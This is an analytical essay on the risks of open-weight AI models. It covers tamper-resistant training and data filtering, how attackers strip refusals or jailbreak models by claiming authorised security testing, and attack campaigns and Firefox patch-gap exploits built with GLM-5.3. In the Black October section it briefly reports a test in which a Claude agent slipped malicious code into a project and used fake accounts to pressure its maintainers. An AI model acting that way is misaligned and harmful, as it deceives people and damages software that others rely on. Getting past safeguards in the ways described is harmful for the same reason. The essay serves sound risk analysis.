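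Even in biology, whether filtering works depends on how it is done. OpenAI tried a form of filtering with gpt-oss, and it was ineffective. It's hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it. The UK AI Security Institute says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering some harmful content, but outsiders don't know how well their methods work. Anthropic has reported that filtering reduced harmful abilities in its own experiments while leaving useful ones in place.

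### Training against simulated attacks

Filtering has to happen before the main training, so developers must plan ahead. A defence they could add to a finished model would be much more convenient.

TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential attempt to build safeguards that survive the release of the weights. The developer retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The developer repeats this with many simulated attacks, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

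In simplified form, the method looks for weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

a × H(attack(w)) + b × L(w)

Here attack(w) is the model after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful it has become, averaged over the attacks. L measures how badly the original model does at ordinary tasks, and a and b set the balance between the two aims. TAR therefore measures harm after an attack, whereas ordinary safety training would use something like H(w), which measures harm only in the model as released.

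O'Brien and colleagues cite two research groups whose later tests found that TAR resisted retraining poorly. It also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to use, and tested circuit breaking instead.

The developer has to guess what the attack will look like. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks. A real attacker can train on different text, change how strongly each example affects the weights, combine two models, or cut parts out of one. A defence that works against one of these attacks may fail against another.

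Late training may also have limits, since a defence that leaves an ability in the weights only makes it hard to reach. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistant training might work better if developers ran it for much longer or during the main training, but they also think it may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

### Several hundred steps or ten thousand

Casper and colleagues write that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers lasts only several hundred steps of retraining. That seems hard to reconcile with the 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance*, especially since O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers.

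| Safeguard | Resistance to retraining | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences added after training | Often thousands or tens of thousands of examples | The defences' own developers |
| Defences added after training | Around several hundred steps at most | Outside researchers |
| Filtered biology data | Up to 10,000 steps | The study's own researchers |

The lower figure is for defences that developers add after a model has learned the harmful material, so an attacker only has to uncover what is already there. The filtered models never learned that material. An attacker has to teach it to them from the beginning, which would explain why the attack takes much longer.

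Outsiders also tend to find weaknesses that a defence's inventors missed. The figure in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the team's attacks on its own models, so it hasn't passed the same kind of test as the lower one. The team has released the models, so anyone can try to beat that figure. I expect it to fall somewhat, but not to a few hundred, because the difference has such a simple explanation.

Some of the confusion arises because some results are given in training examples and others in training steps. A single step usually processes several examples at once. If each step uses 32 examples, then 10,000 examples amount to only about 300 steps. A developer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who breaks the same defence in 300 steps may therefore be describing almost the same amount of retraining. The UK AI Security Institute describes even weaker protection, saying that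 people can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of examples.

Neither figure applies to the refusals of a model like GLM-5.3. Filtering out biology wouldn't have kept them in place, and Anthropic could have edited them away just as easily. The edited model would have helped with a biological weapon but would have had less of the knowledge needed to make one.

### Testing the worst case

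Before releasing a model's weights, developers can test what it could do if attackers removed its safeguards. The testers are given the weights and can retrain the model. The UK AI Security Institute considers this kind of testing one of the two most important ways to manage the risk of open models, along with filtering the training data.

In the best-known example, a 2025 study, OpenAI compared other models with a version of gpt-oss retrained to be harmful. The comparison is important because releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

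*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes results from one of the biology tests, which covered troubleshooting and the practical know-how that experts pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two open models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

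According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. If the addition was small, that is compatible with the company's judgement that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing ones. But a written test can't show whether a model would help someone succeed in a real laboratory, and if several models score close to expert level on a test, it may not be hard enough to tell them apart.

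A worst-case test also gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, though a much better one than a prompt test. OpenAI has some of the world's best specialists in training models, so few attackers could have done more with gpt-oss at the time, but later attackers will have better methods and cheaper computing. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

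These tests are rare. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported retraining it for harm before release. Anthropic did similar work on GLM-5.3, but about a month after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them. If testers don't try to remove a model's safeguards, developers also have an incentive to add superficial ones that do well on prompt tests.

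If a model passes a worst-case test, it matters little that someone can remove its refusals for $1,200. But if it fails, its developer needs a safeguard that attackers can't afford to remove.

### What would count as durable

Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the realistic aim is to make removing it too much trouble. Making removal harder helps only until the attacker has an easier alternative. If another open model has the same ability and no safeguards, for example, even a perfect safeguard won't stop the attacker, who will use that model instead.

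Whether safeguards survive also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they start testing, including their skills, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. This is sensible because a defence that stops one person with a laptop may not stop a government laboratory. With open weights, though, developers have to plan for the most capable person willing to share an altered copy, not just the typical attacker.

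A convincing test would start with two versions of the same model, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive, but a developer could train pairs of increasing size, perhaps with 7, 70 and 700 billion parameters, to see whether the protection weakens as models grow. Each outside team would then get the weights of the models trained on filtered data, three months and $100,000. The teams could retrain the models however they liked, give them any documents and connect them to any tools.

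I would call the safeguard durable if, after the teams had tried to restore the missing ability, the filtered model were no more useful to an attacker than the best open model already available, while the unfiltered version clearly was. The filtered model would also have to match the unfiltered one at ordinary work, including most of biology. The testers should measure this with realistic tasks, because multiple-choice questions reveal too little. If the teams restored the ability for a few thousand dollars, the filter would have delayed attackers by a few weeks at most.

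For hacking, researchers could run a cheaper test now, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public. They could retrain the model on published security material and record how much it costs to raise its score from 81% back to 90.5%. A high cost would support filtering as a technique, but it would help defenders less, because they already have to deal with a model that scores 81%.

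## Whether open models have led to more attacks

Attackers have used open-weight models in real break-ins, and GLM-5.3 can build attacks that once required rare expertise. But the collapse of computer security that some people feared hasn't happened. Public evidence isn't yet enough to show how many attacks would have failed, or never started, if attackers had access only to closed models.

### Lambert's test

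In the autumn, Lambert used the release of GLM-5.3 to test the fears about open models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some people warned of catastrophe if criminals ever got it. GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building exploits, and anyone could download its weights from about the end of August. Lambert argued that if a model this capable were disastrous in public hands, serious harm should have followed. More than a month after the release, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

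The test is useful because it could prove Lambert wrong. But it works only if harm comes quickly and the public hears about it. Criminals need time to find hardware, build tools around a new model and choose targets, and a spy who breaks into a ministry may go unnoticed for months.

The test also can't show what would have happened after a leak in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for more than four months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done most of that work.

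Lambert's opponents also made different predictions. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Fasano and colleagues, who assessed GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in September, said only that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. The lack of a disaster counts against Wiblin's prediction but hardly against Fasano and colleagues' claim, since gangs with better tools might rob more companies without causing a disaster.

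### Black October

Some security experts call October 2026 "Black October" because of an unusual run of serious flaws and break-ins (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #84*). The two most serious flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and had been there for about ten years. An attacker can use them to take over the computer that runs the site.

Researchers found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They had planned to get the fix to users before announcing the problem, but the news came out more than six hours early. On October 21, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks that used the flaws. The security company CrowdStrike then judged that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread exploitation. On October 26, CISA added the flaws to its list of those that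 attackers were exploiting and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix their systems. The listing is consistent with CrowdStrike's judgment, because CISA's list shows that some attackers have used a flaw but not how many.

The month's other incidents had mixed causes. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) describes some in which hackers used AI and others caused by human error. Some involved closed developers' models acting on their own. In one UK AI Security Institute test in July, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainers to accept it, but they refused. Black October therefore provides a lot of evidence about AI and security, but much less about open weights.

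On October 30, Lambert largely stood by his test but admitted that he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He now expects companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software, and he gives more credit to people who had warned of an unstable period. He still thinks people will muddle through.

That is a fair revision, but it makes the forecast harder to disprove. If "fine" covers a long and costly period of repairs, the forecast could still count as correct after a great deal of damage. Lambert could fix this by naming in advance what would prove him wrong, such as attacks that shut hospitals in several cities or stop a country's card payments for days.

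### From forum talk to break-ins

Criminals were interested in open models before GLM-5.3. In June, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some got the model to explain how to get around its own limits. Others just told it they wanted to protect their company from attack. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described the discussions, also said much of the AI-written malware found in real use wasn't very good. Most criminals who wanted to use AI on a large scale didn't yet have the skill.

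KELA, a company that tracks cybercriminals, found similar evidence in leaked chats from the ransomware group The Gentlemen, whose members discussed using Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and uncensored models for coding. One member said he had built a control panel with AI in three days, but stressed that people still had to understand and correct the code.

A program called ARTEX has since reduced the skill an attacker needs. Chinese developers released it as open source in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which companies pay someone to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX uses a team of AI agents to carry out a break-in, from the first scan to the theft of data. It doesn't include a model, so each user connects it to one. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises an FBI notice saying that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August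 against governments, banks, hospitals and many other targets. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible. Some of the systems probably belonged to honest testers.

An attack that uses an open-source hacking tool doesn't necessarily use an open-weight model, because the tool can also run on a closed one. In August, for example, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but that doesn't establish whether the model behind the agents was open.

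Investigators did identify the models used in South Korea, where a hacker broke into several financial companies between late September and early October. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the breaches affected 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. The hacker ran ARTEX mainly on the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The full extent of the breaches and the hacker's identity were still unconfirmed on October 8, according to *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026).

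Attackers used GLM-5.3 in a real crime within about six weeks of its release, but the crime probably didn't depend on the model's ability to build exploits. Vehent (2026) explains in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the attackers changed the identifiers in ordinary queries until the banks' systems returned other people's records. Security testers have been reporting that weakness for twenty years.

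A larger campaign followed in October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a group the company links to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of them, and also described extensive break-ins at two Latin American foreign ministries. A human operator directed the agents and stepped in at important points. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied a mail-server file from 2022 containing old authentication keys, which the agent used to read mailboxes.

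Vehent concludes that attackers no longer need the best models, since middling ones can automate old techniques on a large scale. If so, keeping GLM-5.3 private would have done little to prevent these attacks. Preventing them would have required restricting much weaker models, some of which people downloaded long ago.

The attackers also may not have needed the weights. CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests that the group may have bought access to DeepSeek as a service. In that case, a company could have seen the traffic and closed the account, as Anthropic or OpenAI could have.

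### Six versions of Firefox

Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox is better evidence of what GLM-5.3 adds, because the researchers knew exactly which model they were using and how much help it got.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it sends them to users. It describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention. Until users receive a fix, a period called the patch gap, anyone who recognises it as a security fix can work out which flaw it repairs while users' browsers still have that flaw.

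Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws whose fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public information about later changes to the code, and told it to look for such fixes (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). It then worked without help, and had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose flaws and chain them together.

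GLM-5.3 developed attacks that let a web page read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, even if the visitor clicked on nothing. The attacks worked against all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each took the model 12 to 48 hours, according to noze, and Epoch AI estimates that they cost roughly $1,000 per version. Firefox has about 200 million users, and a criminal could have used such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

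This is more worrying than a good ExploitBench score, because the model also escaped the browser's sandbox, which ExploitBench leaves out. But six successes out of six may overstate its reliability. According to noze, the model escaped the sandbox in every attack through an unpublished flaw, which it had to rediscover each time. If all six attacks relied on the same flaw, they are closer to one discovery repeated six times than to six separate discoveries. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27, after the researchers reported it, so the model would need another way out of the sandbox to attack that version.

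The researchers also tried a similar attack on Chrome, but it failed after they had spent about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. A better model might still succeed.

Closed models can also exploit the patch gap. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working exploits from them. The two experiments had different goals, so they don't show which model is better.

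### An exploit is one step

Lambert's main reason for thinking better exploits won't lead directly to disaster also applies here. A criminal with Epoch AI's web page would still need to get people to visit it and find a way to turn their passwords into money.

Anthropic says that building the exploit has historically been the step of an attack most limited by scarce expertise, though it accepts that there are other steps. It cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. Because of the other steps, how much a cheap exploit helps depends on the attacker. A gang that already runs fake websites and sells stolen passwords may have needed only the exploit, while a teenager with no such business would still have most of the work to do.

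Counts of software flaws don't show whether open models have led to more attacks. Lambert points to an exponential rise in the number of known flaws, but the danger depends on how many of them attackers use. If the number recorded in a year doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers kept exploiting 1.4% of them, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400.

With a much larger total number of flaws, a steady share means attackers would be using more of them, in this example 1,400 instead of 700. The true number could be higher, because attackers would have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

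On the other hand, twice as many exploited flaws wouldn't mean twice as many victims, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. Such counts also don't separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones. Defenders have used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, so the total could have risen steeply even if nobody had published GLM-5.3's weights.

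### Attackers use closed models too

Attackers were using closed models for serious operations before GLM-5.3 existed. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign that ran about 80 to 90% autonomously. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks. Vehent considers these real successes for the companies' monitoring, but points out that monitoring works only while "the attacker chooses to be a customer".

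Criminals can often get a hosted model to cooperate. Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike found four more hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek models between May and August 2026. The groups often presented their work as authorised security testing. Partners of the ransomware groups INC and The Gentlemen made the same claim when a model refused. They ran commercial models through OpenRouter, and a person approved each step. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that they targeted about 62 organisations.

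This makes the effect of open models harder to measure, though it doesn't make them harmless. Suppose a gang that used Claude in May switches to DeepSeek in October. The number of attacks with open models goes up by one while the total stays the same. Anyone who counted only attacks with open models would wrongly conclude that harm had increased. The switch might still help the gang, if Anthropic would otherwise have closed its account before it finished the attack.

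### Why silence is weak evidence

Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because it ran on Anthropic's own service. If a gang runs its own copy of GLM-5.3, no vendor has a record of what the gang asked the model to do. The victim sees only the queries and commands that arrive, which may look the same whichever model wrote them. According to Vehent, no single request in the South Korean attacks looked abnormal.

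Investigators can sometimes recognise the program an attacker uses to run a model. Amazon executives say that tools such as ARTEX leave traces, but that attackers can still move fast and blend in (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). Recognising ARTEX doesn't reveal which model the attacker used, because it can connect to almost any. Recognising Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents, doesn't reveal the model either. The South Korean hacker used it with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

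Most of what outsiders know about the models in recent attacks comes from the attackers' mistakes:

| Attack | Models identified | How investigators found out |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic detected it on its own service |
| South Korean financial companies, 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | The hacker left folders open on the internet |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | DeepSeek and one unidentified model | The attackers' control server sometimes exposed its files |
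| INC and The Gentlemen partners, 2026 | Commercial models run through OpenRouter | The attackers left a folder open on the internet |

The public record probably misses the most capable attackers, because careful attackers don't leave folders open. Even with the agents' transcripts, CrowdStrike couldn't confirm Vapor Panda's second model.

A simple calculation shows how little silence can prove. Suppose that investigators would publicly trace a serious attack to an open model only 20% of the time. If no such attack has happened, there is certain to be silence, leaving aside mistaken reports. If one has happened, there is still an 80% chance of silence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds of an attack by the ratio of those two chances:

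new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 1)

Someone who thought an attack had a 50% chance (odds of 1:1) should lower that to about 44% (odds of 0.8:1).

Investigators would be less likely to miss a large wave of attacks than a single one. If there had been ten attacks, and investigators had an independent 20% chance of tracing each, the chance of tracing none would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Having traced none would then be fairly good evidence against a wave. But the chances may not be independent. If investigators fail each time for the same reason, such as the lack of vendor logs, they could miss ten attacks almost as easily as one.

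The strongest form of Lambert's test avoids this problem. If an attack had cut off electricity across a country, people would have noticed, whichever model the attackers used. No such attack has happened, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least for the first few months after GLM-5.3's release.

Smaller disasters are harder to interpret. Lambert mentions an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, in which hackers may have stolen billions. He doesn't give it much weight, because criminals were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help. Unless investigators learn how the hackers got in and what tools they used, neither side has to change its view.

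### Open models in defence

Open models may also have prevented attacks, but prevented attacks are even harder to count. Z.ai reported 2,436 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Accounts differ on how serious the flaws are. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were "critical and high", while SC Media put 1,097 at medium to high severity. The two figures probably describe the same flaws, and both depend on Z.ai's own ratings. The difference matters because maintainers can often leave a medium flaw for later but need to fix a critical one quickly. Finding a flaw protects users only after maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix.

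The July break-in at Hugging Face is a more direct example. OpenAI's models hacked OpenAI's internal systems before reaching Hugging Face's, according to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*. Axios names GLM-5.2 as the open model Hugging Face turned to when the leading American models refused to help.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, not to stop it. But investigators have to establish what intruders touched before anyone can be sure they are gone, and delay can increase the damage.

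### Data that would settle the question

Investigators usually try to establish how an attacker got in and what they took. To measure the effect of open models, they would also need to record which model the attacker used, where it ran, which steps it carried out, and how sure they are of each answer. Where it ran matters because a company that sells access to DeepSeek can keep logs and ban customers, and attackers can avoid that control completely only by hosting the model themselves.

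The choice of cases matters just as much. An agency such as CISA could pick 300 serious break-ins at random each year and pay for a full investigation of each, whether or not anyone suspected AI use. The model would remain unknown in many cases, but the sample wouldn't consist mainly of attackers who accidentally left a folder exposed.

Researchers could then compare attacks that need a new exploit with attacks that start with a stolen password. GLM-5.3 should make more difference to the first kind, especially when attackers build the exploit from a published fix before users receive it. Suppose attacks using new exploits rose from 20 to 60 in the six months after the weights came out, while attacks using stolen passwords rose only from 200 to 220. That would suggest that models able to build exploits had made a difference. To tell whether open models were responsible, researchers would have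 to repeat the comparison after several open and closed releases and see which kind of release the increases tended to follow.

Rerunning known attacks would also help. Testers could copy a victim's systems and attack the copy with the open model the criminals used, then with closed models that anyone can buy, with their safeguards on, and then with ordinary hacking tools. If only the open model succeeded, its release probably made the attack possible, but if they all succeeded, the main problem was the victim's weak defences. The South Korean break-ins would be a good place to start, because CrowdStrike recovered the hacker's ARTEX settings and session records.

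## How developers and governments decide what to release

The preparation window is the time defenders have after a dangerous ability appears in closed models and before it appears in open ones. The developer of a closed model can restrict access to it, but can't stop other developers from publishing a model with the same abilities. Restriction therefore gives defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on what they do with that time.

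### The 143 days before GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, as KIberblick reports. The 143 days between them are a reasonable estimate of the open model's lag in building exploits, where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was probably further behind at attacking whole networks, so the lag there may have been longer.

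Few defenders could use all 143 days. A company outside Project Glasswing had to wait until June for Fable 5, then lost access for 18 days because of the government's order. Even when the company had access, Fable 5 passed hacking requests to an older model, so the company may never have been able to use Mythos's abilities to search its own software for flaws.

Defenders also need time for each step of a repair. Users are safe before the open model arrives only if

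time to find + check + fix + install < 143 days

Suppose a model finds a flaw on day 20. Reviewers take 40 days to confirm and report it, the software's maintainers release a fix 30 days later, and most users install it within another 60. It could therefore be day 150 before most users have the fix, so many are still exposed when the weights are released, even though nobody was especially slow.

### Repairs during the window

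Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The May figures below come from an Anthropic notice quoted by Openwall (2026), and the September figures come from VulnCheck (2026), a security company. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the November count.

| Date | Days since April 7 | Fixed | Reported but not marked fixed |
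|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 45 | 97 | 1,499 |
| September 8 | 154 | 202 | 2,096 |
| November 2 | 209 | 217 | 4,866 |

Eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the ledger listed about 9% of the reported flaws as fixed. By November the share had fallen to about 4%, because new reports arrived much faster than fixes.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure for November, when 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, had been patched. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. By Anthropic's broader count, maintainers patched about three flaws a day between May 22 and November 2, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day.

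Neither count includes repairs that Glasswing's members made to their own products. Anthropic says that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The two counts therefore understate the good the programme has done, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

The backlog is also less serious than it looks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received from Anthropic as not being security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck had identified 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two. VulnCheck sells data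 about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but Anthropic itself publishes the ledger figures.

Checking possible flaws is the slowest step in Anthropic's process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new scanner lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This helps projects with spare staff, but for volunteers it mostly shifts the backlog from Anthropic to them.

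AI can't yet do all the repairs either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else, and some patches passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws aren't typical of the whole backlog, but an engineer still has to check the patches.

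### Designing safeguards for a short lag

If open models trail by only a few months, closed developers should be strictest about abilities that no open model has yet. Once attackers can download a model that builds a certain kind of exploit, blocking the same work on a closed service stops fewer of them. The block still stops attackers who can't run a large model, but it also stops defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. Developers could review their filters after each major open release and loosen some of them for verified defenders.

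A short lag means builders need to plan for attackers with a model as capable as last spring's best closed one. The travel agency can't make open-source maintainers work faster, but it can install their fixes the day they come out instead of once a month. In the example above, installing the fix in 10 days instead of 60 would have protected the agency 43 days before the weights were released.

### What each release choice can prevent

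Developers of closed models increasingly decide customer by customer who gets access, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give vetted security workers looser limits. In October, Anthropic merged its verification programme and Project Glasswing into three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

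Z.ai took a similar approach during the two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. It limited access to selected partners, added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying weights.

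The weights came out under a new licence. ifeng reports that it allows commercial use and further training, and that it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That requirement may influence large cloud companies, but criminals would ignore it. Z.ai's model card has since shown 410,074 downloads in one month.

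The delay also left out a smaller model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash while it was still holding back the main model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Flash has 320 billion parameters and the main model has 753 billion. Anthropic later found that Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for about $20, so a careful delay would have covered both models.

| Choice | What it can prevent | What remains once comparable weights are public |
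|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a closed model | Unvetted customers using its most dangerous abilities | Vetted defenders may still have a better model |
| Public and restricted versions | Ordinary customers using the restricted functions | Some protection against casual misuse of that service |
| Short delay before publishing weights | Attackers getting the model before partners test it | Only the fixes that users have already installed |
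| Downloads for approved users | Strangers getting the weights, if no recipient leaks them | Nothing against people who use the other model |
| Permanent withholding | People running that model outside the developer's control | Nothing against people who use the other model |

At three patches a day, maintainers could fix about 45 of the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger during a two-week delay. A short delay therefore helps most if partners focus on the few flaws that would do the most damage. Withholding a model permanently can give maintainers more time, but only until another developer catches up.

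### From an attacker's profile to a release decision

Developers need to decide which attackers they are worried about before they test a model. Zhang's taxonomy, completed in June 2026, describes an attacker by six attributes, such as skill, money and time, and divides each into levels. Developers write down the attacker's levels before testing so that they can't change the attacker to suit the results.

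They then choose tests that fit the attacker. To learn whether a model helps amateurs, for example, they could compare amateurs who use the model with others who don't. A profile also makes the results easier to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because the statement specifies the attacker, readers can see that it has little bearing on a lone amateur. But Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so the taxonomy can improve a test without settling whether a developer should publish the model.

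Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a way to make that decision in November. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Identify how publishing the weights could increase misuse or accidents.
2. Set a threshold for unacceptable risk.
3. Test what attackers could do after modifying the model, and compare it with models that already exist.
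4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Choose safeguards that suit the zone.
6. Assign responsibility for the decision and for what happens after release.

A model crosses the threshold when the combined risk from where people will run it, who might misuse it, and what they could make it do is more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues leave this to overall judgement and give no formula, so two careful developers could reach opposite answers. They refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but published weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

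A developer can openly release the weights of a green model if the risk stays acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. The developer restricts access to a yellow model or releases it in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service, and suspends the release of a red model. A staged release is weakest at its end, because publishing the weights removes the restrictions that made a yellow model tolerable. The developer should first have evidence that the model has become green, but Tse and colleagues give no measurable test for that change.

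The accepted level of danger can rise gradually from one release to the next, so Tse and colleagues want developers using their framework to review the cumulative trend periodically and move the threshold if necessary.

*Beyond the Binary* describes the options between open and closed release in more detail. Most models would stay open to everyone. For the most capable ones, verified researchers could download the weights under security rules, as they do with sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could work with a model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

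The larger difference is who sets the standard. In the Concordia and Z.ai framework, the developer largely judges its own model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and tests with outside specialists. A developer could then present a safety case, which sets out its claims about the model's safety and the evidence and reasoning behind them. This arrangement would make it harder for a company to approve its own model, but the institutes would need staff, access to the weights and enough time before the planned release.

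### GLM-5.3 under the framework

Two of the framework's four considerations clearly count against releasing GLM-5.3. Anyone who downloads it can run it without monitoring, and every kind of attacker gets it at the same time. Copies with its refusals removed were also online within days.

How capable an open model looks depends on which model it is compared with. Z.ai's model card includes results from ExploitGym, a test of building exploits with 869 tasks. With six hours for each task, GLM-5.3 solved 130, Kimi K3 solved 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to how close a model is to the best closed models, and by that standard GLM-5.3 was well behind. For misuse, Kimi K3 is the better comparison because attackers could already download it, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison shows what releasing GLM-5.3 added. GLM-5.3 solved almost twice as many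 tasks as Kimi K3.

Society's defences weren't ready either. Maintainers had thousands of reported bugs still to fix, and Epoch AI soon showed that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox in the time between a fix being published and users receiving it.

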